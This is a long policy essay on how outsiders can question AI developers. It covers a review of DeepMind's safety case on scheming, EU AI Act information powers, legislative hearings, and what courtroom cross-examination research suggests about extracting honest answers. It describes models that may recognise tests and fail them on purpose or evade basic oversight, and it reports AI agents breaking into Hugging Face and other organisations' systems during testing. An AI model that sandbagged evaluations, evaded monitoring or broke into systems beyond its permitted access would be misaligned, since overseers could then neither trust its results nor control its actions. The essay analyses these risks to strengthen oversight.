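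- DeepMind hasn't described its human oversight in practical terms, or shown that methods designed for employees would work on AI systems that act faster and produce more than people can check.
- Tests of a model can't justify deploying it unless the company also shows that it controls later changes, protects its testing software from interference, and has the governance and safety culture to act on bad results.

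These arguments don't show that the model was dangerous, and a regulator who took them that way would make a mistake much like the one the reviewers found in DeepMind's case.

These objections also differ in how much they reveal about DeepMind. The complaint about product testing would apply to most AI developers, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. An objection that reviewers would raise against every safety case, good or bad, shouldn't change anyone's opinion of a particular one. The discovery that nine of 11 tests were near-copies is more informative, because many test suites wouldn't have that fault and DeepMind could fix it.

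Barrett and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to testing. They say that systems that could cause severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of about one in a billion, and that nobody can demonstrate this by observing behaviour alone. The arithmetic supports them, because to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion independent trials without a failure, under conditions that match real use. No developer of large AI models could meet that standard today, so it rules out every current safety case that relies mainly on tests. Anyone who accepts it should oppose high-stakes deployment generally. The alternative is to name another standard, and DeepMind's case doesn't supply one.

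### Reasons to discount the review

The reviewers held DeepMind's paper to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether the company had used it for one. The published evidence is mixed. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case when it reports that the model stayed below DeepMind's alert threshold, which suggests the case had some practical role. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Both points better fit a research exercise. DeepMind's case was unusually good as a research paper. The reviewers praised its clear structure and open-source tests, and most developers have published nothing comparable.

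Several of the review's complaints are about missing documents, such as a log of hazards, a model of the deployed system, and a target for acceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues noted that these might exist inside Google. With more contact, they could have asked for the documents at the start, and they say they might then have rejected the case quickly and waited for them. Some of their four person-months went into reconstructing analysis that DeepMind may already have done.

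It is also hard to tell how much the method contributed. Before the structured work began, all six reviewers read the case independently and wrote down their doubts. Many of the later findings were already in these notes, particularly those of the reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance. A few good points from the first reading did not appear in the structured analysis, including that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. The reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so it influenced even their first reading. Measuring the method's value would require giving the same case to a similar team that hadn't learned the method, and the review includes no such comparison.

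Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, also helped to create Assurance 2.0. This is a reason to be cautious about the review's conclusion that the method worked well, and to give less weight to the places where DeepMind merely departed from CAE guidance. His involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and readers can check most of them against DeepMind's paper.

### What Google has done since

DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply to the review. Google released a new version of its framework on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, but it doesn't mention the reviewers' work.

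Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level", with a process for reducing and accepting the risk. A model reaches this level if it is good enough at both that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The framework defines stealth here as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a much lower bar than top human-level stealth. Once a model reaches the level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from sensitive uses inside the company.

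Google requires a safety case only at its higher "critical" levels. A model could therefore reach the level for stealth and situational awareness without Google having to write the kind of document Barrett and colleagues reviewed. The framework cites DeepMind's 2025 paper only "for reference", in a footnote to its definition of a safety case.

Later models have also made the 2025 argument out of date, since a model with more situational awareness is better placed to recognise a test and fail it on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, reports success rates of almost 100% on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model's results on other challenges were uneven, so it remained below the alert threshold, and its stealth was similar to its predecessor's. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety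 report for a newer Google model, thezvi describes that model as much more aware of when it is being tested, though it was unclear how much this affected the results.

DeepMind had anticipated some of this by limiting its argument to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers worried that this limit didn't depend on any measurable change in the model, even though the company was working to improve abilities that could invalidate the argument. Planning and awareness of its surroundings make a model more useful to customers, but also better at scheming. The short period also makes outside review less useful, because a three-month review that began on the day of publication would leave only a month in which anyone could use both the safety case and the criticism of it.

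### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

People who build a safety case spend months collecting reasons to believe it, so they tend to interpret new information as further support. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this confirmation bias a natural danger of the work. They write that competent outside reviewers are a good defence but usually review the case only occasionally and towards the end. By then, the developer may have announced a release date, and a serious objection will be hard to accept.

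Barrett and colleagues followed advice they credit to Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist, and examined the case with the aim of showing that the system was not safe to deploy. This aim changes what reviewers look for. Reviewers who ask when ordinary oversight last failed to prevent a disaster may think of CrowdStrike, whereas those who ask whether it usually prevents disasters will think of many companies where nothing went wrong.

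The same attitude can produce too many objections. A reviewer needs to find only one serious flaw, while the developer has to fix them all, and someone whose job is to find fault will probably find some in a sound case too. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution leads developers to gather unnecessary evidence and can even lead to good systems being rejected. One remedy is to make reviewers state what evidence would answer each defeater. If a reviewer can't think of any, they may be objecting to AI systems in general and not to this safety case.

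It may also matter whether the critic believes the criticism. A reviewer who argues the other side only because it is their job may stop once the list of objections looks long enough. Che and Kartik's work on advisers is a reason to include someone who sincerely doubts the developer's claim, rather than giving the role to whoever is available.

To keep reviewers independent, Barrett and colleagues recommended that team members write down their own assessments before discussing the case. Reviewers should also identify the weakest parts and the likeliest routes to harm before reading the developer's views on either. The safety case should name the company as its author, rather than individual employees, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism when a colleague's name is on the work.

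### Using language models to find defeaters

Thinking of defeaters takes expertise and imagination, and reviewers have to do it again whenever the system changes. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) proposes giving part of the job to large language models. In early results on two systems, the models found both known defeaters and feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. *SmartGSN* (2024), which describes an online tool for managing assurance cases, lists two other research groups working on the same idea.

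Software can check the logic of a safety case too. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies an automated reasoning program to cases written under Assurance 2.0. Such a program could confirm that DeepMind's conclusion follows from its two premises. It wouldn't take CrowdStrike into account unless someone entered that example, whereas a language model might suggest it without prompting.

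The number of defeaters a model produces is a poor measure of its usefulness. *SmartGSN* quotes a definition of a defeater as any gap in knowledge that prevents "complete or perfect confidence", and a fluent model could list such gaps indefinitely. If a model generated 200 doubts about a safety case, ten of which mattered, a reviewer who needed 15 minutes to assess each one would spend 50 hours finding the ten. If an expert wrote down 20 doubts, eight of which mattered, a colleague could check them all in five hours. Researchers have started to work on this problem, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about using software to judge the doubts that language models produce.

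An organiser can estimate how many serious flaws reviewers have missed by planting errors in the safety case. A long list of flaws doesn't show how many remain, whether it comes from a model or a person. Suppose the organiser secretly adds ten errors, and the reviewers find seven of them along with 14 genuine flaws. If the genuine flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewers have found about 70% of them, so the case contains about 20 genuine flaws, six of which nobody has noticed. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true number could be higher.

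Two reviewers who work separately can make a similar estimate without planting any flaws. If the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists, then the first reviewer found 60% of the flaws the second did. If the first reviewer's 12 are also about 60% of the total, the total is about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. This works only if the reviewers miss flaws for different reasons. Two copies of the same language model, or two engineers with the same training, would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and their close agreement would make the case look more thoroughly checked than it was.

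## Questions backed by law

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case suspected that Google had some of the documents they wanted, but they couldn't make the company hand them over. A public body with legal powers sometimes can. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models. It can also inspect a model, but it may not be able to interview the people who built it. Legislators in New York and London have questioned company representatives in public. New York's councillors heard witnesses under oath but didn't inspect any models.

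### How the EU can question a developer

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when dialogue isn't sufficient.

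The mildest of those powers is a written request, and the European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the current rules. The Commission can ask for the documents the act requires a developer to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

In the earlier example of the biological weapons filter, the log contained one run that scored 92% and a later one that scored 99%. If the Commission asked for every run and the developer sent only the second, each number in the reply would be true, but the developer could still be fined because the reply would be "incomplete".

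The reply comes from people authorised to represent the company. Lawyers may write it, but the company remains fully responsible for it. The Commission therefore gets the company's official answer, which many people may have worked on since an engineer first supplied the facts. Articles 91 and 92 don't mention interviews with staff. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, the Commission can interview people, take statements or carry out inspections only if it takes on the powers of a market surveillance authority, the type of body that polices products on sale.

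The AI Office does have those powers over some AI systems (products built on models), under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these include systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office can conduct interviews when it inspects these systems. An investigation of a company's chatbot could therefore include interviews that an investigation of the underlying model could not. This distinction is odd, since the same engineers may work on both.

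For these AI systems, the office can also send a "simple" request, which companies do not have to answer. A company that does answer can be fined if its reply is incorrect or misleading. A refusal can therefore be informative, as in the economic models of disclosure.

### Getting past the written answer

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's response to an information request isn't enough to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of the whole EU. It must first consult the board of national representatives that advises on the act, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access to the model, it can hold a structured dialogue with the developer about internal testing and safeguards.

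The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) specifies what access the Commission can ask for. This includes access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Most outside evaluators have had far less access.

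The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. If a company could see the tests, it might work out what the Commission suspected and prepare its explanations.

False answers can lead to large fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for a negligent false answer as well as a deliberate one. A manager who says a safeguard works without having checked could therefore expose the company to a fine, which gives the company a good reason to check before answering.

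Even a large fine won't deter lying much if the lie is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million, and a truthful answer would cost it €100 million in delayed sales. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most €30 million, and lying looks cheaper. With a 50% chance, the expected fine is up to €300 million. The Commission's power to evaluate models matters partly because it raises the chance of discovery, even when the Commission never uses it.

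Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can reopen a closed case if it later discovers that it relied on false or incomplete information. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if its initial assessment finds an infringement.

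Very few people will see the answers, because the Commission must generally protect business secrets. A company facing a fine can ask for access to the file, but normally only its named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the unredacted version. Former employees who might recognise a false statement have no comparable access, and the same is true of private answers to METR.

### The first requests

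Before August, the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Claude Mythos Preview after "four to five meetings", according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety and security, including the use of independent evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, but didn't name them. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the training-data group alone,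 so it's unclear from the total how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and mentioned several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had disclosed serious incidents over the summer. During testing, more than 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

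By early November, the AI Office was still studying the companies' replies to its first round of questions but had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific ones about these incidents, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported after Virkkunen spoke to journalists in Lisbon. The AI Office asked how many incidents had happened, which models were responsible and which incidents took place in Europe. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says that the Commission had sent each company two requests and received replies on 24 November.

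Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published the answers. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed the incident reports the act requires, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

If she is right, a second letter may not help much. The threat of a fine can make a company search its records or admit that it doesn't know, but the search won't find an event that nobody recorded. The Commission should ask how each company looks for escaped agents, and how many of the known incidents those methods detected before an outsider complained.

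The Commission has reasons not to rely on letters alone and is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month or in January. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

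The companies may argue that some of the questions fall outside the law. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. That seems sensible as policy, since a model can harm the people whose systems it attacks whether or not its developer has released it. It is less clear whether a court would read the act this way. If it didn't, the Commission's powers could be weakest during internal testing, when outsiders have the least information of their own.

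### False statements under American state law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, penalizes some false safety claims even when nobody has asked a question. As enacted, it forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

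The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

SB 53 mostly requires documents. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law doesn't create a power to interview the staff behind those documents, although an attorney general who sued could seek testimony as in any other lawsuit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

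These laws could make ordinary questions more useful. If a company writes in a safety report that its filter covers every product, an evaluator who asks whether that is still true has both the company's reputation and the threat of a penalty as leverage. But that threat also gives companies another reason to keep their claims vague.

### Under oath in New York

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under oath. Meta had agreed to attend, but the other three agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas (legal orders to appear), according to Council Speaker Julie Menin in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported that the city is now taking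 legal action, so a company that resists can delay even compulsory questioning.

The companies chose their own witnesses. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities. The other three sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. An oath makes a deliberate lie risky, but a policy director can truthfully say "I don't know" about a test that an engineer could describe in detail. The council also called three former employees of AI companies, whom Chen (2026) lists in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*.

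Menin asked the four company witnesses to commit not to release any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by a third party the company hadn't chosen. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported their replies in Spanish, so the original wording may have differed slightly. None of the reported replies contains the commitment Menin asked for.

| What the witness said | What it amounts to | What an outsider could check |
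|---|---|---|
| OpenAI won't release models it doesn't consider safe | General assurance | Very little, since OpenAI decides what counts as safe |
| OpenAI has delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again if necessary | A testable claim about the past, with a loose promise attached | The dates of the delays, the reasons and what changed |
| Third parties and the US and UK governments take part in OpenAI's evaluations | Testable claim | Who tested which version, and what they found |
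| Anthropic publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are | Testable claim | Whether the reports contain such estimates |
| Meta has a safety system with several layers | General assurance | Little, until Meta identifies the layers |
| Meta didn't want to be imprecise about the size of the risks | No answer on the size of the risks | Whether Meta has made any internal estimate |
| Science can't yet support precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks, according to Google | Admission of ignorance | Whether Google sounds more certain in other documents |

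OpenAI could keep the apparently firm promise in its first answer while releasing a model that failed every outside test, as long as its managers sincerely considered the model safe. The company treated the question as one about its own judgement, which Menin was trying to avoid.

Still, a company could have an honest reason to refuse Menin's wording. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests on a perfectly safe model, and each has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm. The chance of at least one failure is 87%. A developer held literally to its promise could rarely release anything unless it ran fewer tests or made them easier. A promise not to release a model that fails any outside evaluation, no matter who runs it or how badly, would also let careless evaluators block releases.

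Narrower questions would have been harder to avoid. Councillors could have asked each company which tests it had set a pass mark for in advance, who could overrule a failure, and whether anyone had ever done so. They could also have asked which independent evaluator each company would accept if someone else made the choice, and a company that rejected all of them would have had to explain why.

The witnesses' answers also seem to conflict. Graham pointed to Anthropic's published estimates of how likely some threats are, though he called the work complex and nuanced. Friend said the science wasn't rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for certain catastrophic risks. Menin concluded that "no company here, can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening". Both witnesses could be right if Anthropic's estimates are rough or cover less extreme events. An auditor would have asked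 Graham for one of the figures, then asked Friend why Google considered it too unreliable to use.

Friend's admission is probably more informative than any of the assurances. Google DeepMind had described one of its models as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm if misaligned. That claim doesn't need an exact probability, but since the company has so little confidence in such estimates, it should explain what "almost certainly" means.

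### The same questions in London

Eight days later, a committee of the UK House of Commons questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that the committee had sent them ten questions on 22 September, and that it also heard from four former employees and senior officials. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee wanted written replies before the hearing. Written replies save scarce hearing time, because members can skip the opening statements of principle and ask about whatever a company left out.

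OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to testable commitments in London, where MPs raised the possibility of the intelligence services or the AI Security Institute warning a company about a model. Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith said the company would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company would treat such a warning as a top priority and could halt the training or release of any model it controlled.

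"Convincing" leaves the decision with Anthropic, and "could" is weaker than "would". But an outsider could still tell whether a warning had arrived and what the company did next. Both witnesses also acknowledged that they don't always control models that other firms host. That admission is important for anyone relying on an emergency off switch, and a questioner could follow up by asking what share of use takes place on systems the developer can't shut down.

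Duff Gordon also gave the example of GPT-6.1 Astra. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had abandoned the model's release because "it didn't refuse enough". That makes OpenAI's claim in New York about past delays easier to believe, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a less obvious failure.

Legislators can sometimes compare a witness's answers with ones the witness gave earlier. In 2023, a House of Lords committee asked whether Meta and Microsoft could recall an unsafe AI model. Rob Sherman of Meta talked about responsible use by other companies, and Owen Larter, then at Microsoft, didn't respond, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*. Both men testified again in October 2026, with Larter now representing Google DeepMind. MPs could have repeated the 2023 question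 and asked what had changed since.

Legislators can also check companies' claims by questioning former employees. At a US Senate hearing in 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman had privately assured him there would be safeguards against the dangers they discussed. Senator Josh Hawley said that by calling people who had worked inside the companies, "today we start to test those promises" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Former employees can suggest where to look, but their knowledge goes out of date, and some left because they disagreed with the company. Legislators should use their testimony to decide which records to request, as an evaluator would use a tip from current staff.

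### Why legal force is not enough

Public hearings allow very little time. METR could go back to Anthropic several times about a single point, but a committee questioning four companies might manage a few minutes on each topic, and every member may want to raise a different one. A witness can use up that time by giving a long, general answer.

Regulators also need people who know how to use their legal powers. Several British regulators told a parliamentary committee that a lack of resources limited their oversight of AI more than a lack of statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has tested some of the most advanced models, but its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it can't stop a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous. Infobae also reports that the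 institute depends on companies to hand over their models voluntarily. Ideally, experts would write the questions for bodies that can legally require an answer.

Secrecy is a particular problem for public questioning, because a company can reasonably refuse to explain in an open hearing how somebody got past its biological weapons filter. The EU's confidential procedure handles that objection better, but it keeps the answer from outsiders who might dispute it. A legislature could protect the details while still allowing some outside scrutiny by having a cleared expert read them in private and then report whether they support the company's public statement.

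A right to silence may also protect some answers. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could compel a company to supply facts and documents but not to admit an infringement. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could ask "which versions ran without the filter?" but perhaps not "did you break the law by releasing them?" This would be a fairly small limitation, since the factual question is usually better. In the United States, companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, but individual witnesses do and can refuse to give answers that might lead to their prosecution.

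The hardest problem is that penalties can make honest people less forthcoming. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure after METR asked for details. If the company had faced a fine for negligence, its lawyers might have approved only a narrow first answer, and an engineer might have hesitated to volunteer a doubt. But the threat of a fine might also have led someone to check the facts before the company first replied. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI developers.

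Regulators could encourage companies to be candid by treating a prompt correction much more leniently than an error somebody else exposes, and by letting companies mark which statements they have verified and which are estimates. The European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine, which leaves room for this approach. Companies would still have to believe that the leniency was real, and they would probably judge that by what happens to the first one that admits a mistake.

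## Cross-examination in court

Legislators can put a company's witnesses under oath, but they rarely have the time or the internal records to test the answers. A trial can provide both, because each side sees the other's documents in advance and its lawyers may spend days cross-examining the other's witnesses.

John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination "beyond any doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Psychologists have since tested it on people whose accounts they could check, and found it much less effective than he claimed. But a British scandal over faulty accounting software suggests that it can work well when the questioner has the right records.

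### The working parts

According to *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), lawyers cross-examine witnesses for two main reasons. They want the witness to agree to facts that help their own side, and they want to discredit harmful evidence or the person who gave it. Neither aim is the same as finding the truth. Courts rely on the opposing side to correct misleading impressions and on a neutral judge or jury to weigh the result.

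Lawyers mostly ask leading questions, which suggest the answer they want. Open questions produce more accurate answers from children, but legal writers have called them "disastrous" in cross-examination because the witness might volunteer something damaging. An auditor who interviews a developer's staff, by contrast, needs them to volunteer information.

In the invented filter example, a cross-examiner might say: "Your statement mentions one run of this test. Here is the log. There were two, weren't there?" The engineer, having already committed to an account, can still explain the second run but can't easily deny it.

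| Part of cross-examination | What it contributes | What an AI auditor usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of documents before trial | The questioner sees relevant records, including harmful ones | Whatever the developer agrees to share |
| A committed statement | The witness can't adjust the story to fit the evidence | System cards and written answers, usually unsworn |
| Leading questions | The witness has less room to evade | Freedom to ask them, but no power to make anyone answer |
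| Confrontation with records | A false answer becomes hard to maintain | Only the records and test results the auditor has managed to get |
| A neutral judge | Somebody with no stake decides what the answers are worth | Nobody, since the auditor both asks the questions and weighs the answers |

The European Commission can fill the first gap by demanding documents. The last gap is harder for it to fill, because the Commission both investigates developers and decides whether to fine them.

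### What it does to honest witnesses

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed 22 adult students a video of a staged theft and recorded what each remembered. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister tried to get the students to change their accounts on four points. About 73% changed their accounts on at least one point. The students abandoned right answers as well as wrong ones, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%.

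This was a small experiment, and later work suggests that the type of question matters. In one online experiment, 151 adults answered questions about a mock crime and then faced courtroom-style questions a few days later. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. About 77 of every 100 first answers had been right, so the changes turned about 25 right answers into wrong ones and only 12 wrong answers into right ones. At those rates, questioning would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 62% of the first answers were right.

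Forgetting may explain much of that decline, since people who got plain questions both times also became less accurate. Questions containing "not", such as "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", most clearly harmed accuracy. Leading questions did no harm in that experiment, but strongly leading questions did the most harm in a University of Lincoln study. Giving the Lincoln witnesses a guidance booklet beforehand didn't protect them.

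Children are much easier to talk out of correct answers. Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station and interviewed them six weeks later. After another eight months, an interviewer tried to reverse each child's answers to four yes-or-no questions, whether or not the answers were right. Zajac and colleagues recount that 85% of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all of them, leaving their accuracy no better than chance. Nine- and ten-year-olds were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

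In a related experiment, a friendly interviewer asked the children the plain questions again a week after the cross-examination, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. They had remembered what happened but had given in to the pressure. Engineers are adults and can check a log before answering, but an auditor who wins a concession under pressure should still return to the point later with an open question, to see whether the witness still believes it.

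### Liars and the overconfident

Wigmore's supporters could reply that some harm to honest witnesses is acceptable if cross-examination catches liars. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, tested whether it does with 149 children who took part in a staged event. They coached some to allege wrongdoing they hadn't seen and others to deny wrongdoing they had seen. Cross-examination got the truth out of coached children more effectively than repeating the original questions did, but it also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations.

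Results like these help a listener only if liars back down more often than honest people do. In Zajac, Irvine and colleagues' *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (2016), 65 children aged six to 11 each played three computer games with a parent. About half of the parents coached their children to claim that two activities had happened when they hadn't. For the other children, both activities had happened. Cross-examination made the liars more accurate and the truth-tellers less accurate to a corresponding degree, so a change in a child's story didn't indicate whether the original story was a lie.

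A confident witness who is sincerely mistaken is a different problem, because there is no lie to expose. In another experiment, 128 people watched testimony from accurate and mistaken eyewitnesses. After identifying a suspect, some witnesses had been told that they picked the right person, which can make a mistaken witness look as convincing as an accurate one. Under cross-examination, most witnesses admitted that this feedback might have influenced their memories. Watching the cross-examination still did not make people better at telling who was mistaken.

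An AI company's staff may receive the same kind of feedback when managers praise a reassuring test result. An auditor can get an engineer to admit that the praise may have affected their confidence, but would learn more from notes the engineer made before the praise.

### Whether listeners notice bad science

A cross-examiner may expose a serious flaw and still fail to persuade anyone that it matters. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent about 30 years studying how courts handle scientific evidence, and summarises that work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999) reports an experiment in which cross-examination helped mock jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a test failed to measure what it was supposed to.

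Chorn and Kovera found a similar failure in 2019, as Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* explains. They gave 111 judges and 95 attorneys a description of an expert's intelligence test. In some versions the test was unreliable, and in others the psychologist who gave it already expected a particular result. These differences didn't affect whether judges would admit the evidence or whether attorneys would try to exclude it. In a simulated trial with 192 mock jurors, a well-informed cross-examination didn't help the jurors either, even when the expert admitted that her expectations could have made the test invalid.

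This is discouraging for public hearings about AI, because many flaws in safety tests are of the type that jurors missed. For example, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case thought that a test of stealth mostly measured persuasion. A legislator could get a witness to concede this flaw without anyone in the room understanding why it matters.

According to Kovera's summary, calling a rival expert often makes jurors doubt both experts, so it doesn't reliably help them tell good evidence from bad. It helped when the rival used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and explain how each one undermined the conclusion. A technical auditor could do much the same by showing non-specialists a few of the actual test questions.

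### One investigator or two opponents

In some legal systems, called inquisitorial, a judge, rather than the opposing lawyers, leads the investigation. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares the two approaches mathematically. In its model, hearing from two opposing parties is better than relying on the arbitrator's own investigation, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. This supports the economic case for advocates, but the result is theoretical and assumes idealised people.

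Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used laboratory experiments to study what decision-makers do when the decisive facts never come out. Shin's theory predicts that decision-makers will react differently under the two systems. AI auditors will often face this situation and should decide in advance whether an unanswered question counts against the developer.

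A newer experiment by Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) found that the inquisitorial system was associated with lower spending on litigation and fewer settlements, and tended to strengthen deterrence. These outcomes matter when choosing a procedure, but none of them measures how many hidden facts come out.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The closest parallel to an AI developer's self-report comes from the British Post Office. In 2000, it introduced a computer system called Horizon in branches that self-employed subpostmasters ran under contract. Horizon recorded every sale and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for crimes such as theft and false accounting.

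The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) records that the Post Office blamed carelessness, fault or crime by the subpostmasters. It had also publicly denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

Fujitsu, the Post Office's supplier, ran Horizon, and the Post Office had to ask it for detailed audit data under an arrangement that included charges. One issue in court was whether the charges had discouraged the Post Office from asking. A business that builds a product on someone else's AI model is in a similar position when it assures customers that the product is safe.

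Earlier courts accepted Horizon's figures partly because, from 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters rarely could, because Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster from Surrey, her barrister cross-examined a Fujitsu engineer, but her lawyers had not obtained all the records they wanted. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison.

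A group of 555 subpostmasters then sued the Post Office in the High Court, before Mr Justice Fraser. The first main trial, in late 2018, concerned their contracts. While cross-examining Mrs Stubbs, one of the claimants, the Post Office maintained that it had investigated her shortfalls. Neither she nor her MP had ever seen any results, though she said the Post Office had promised the MP a full investigation.

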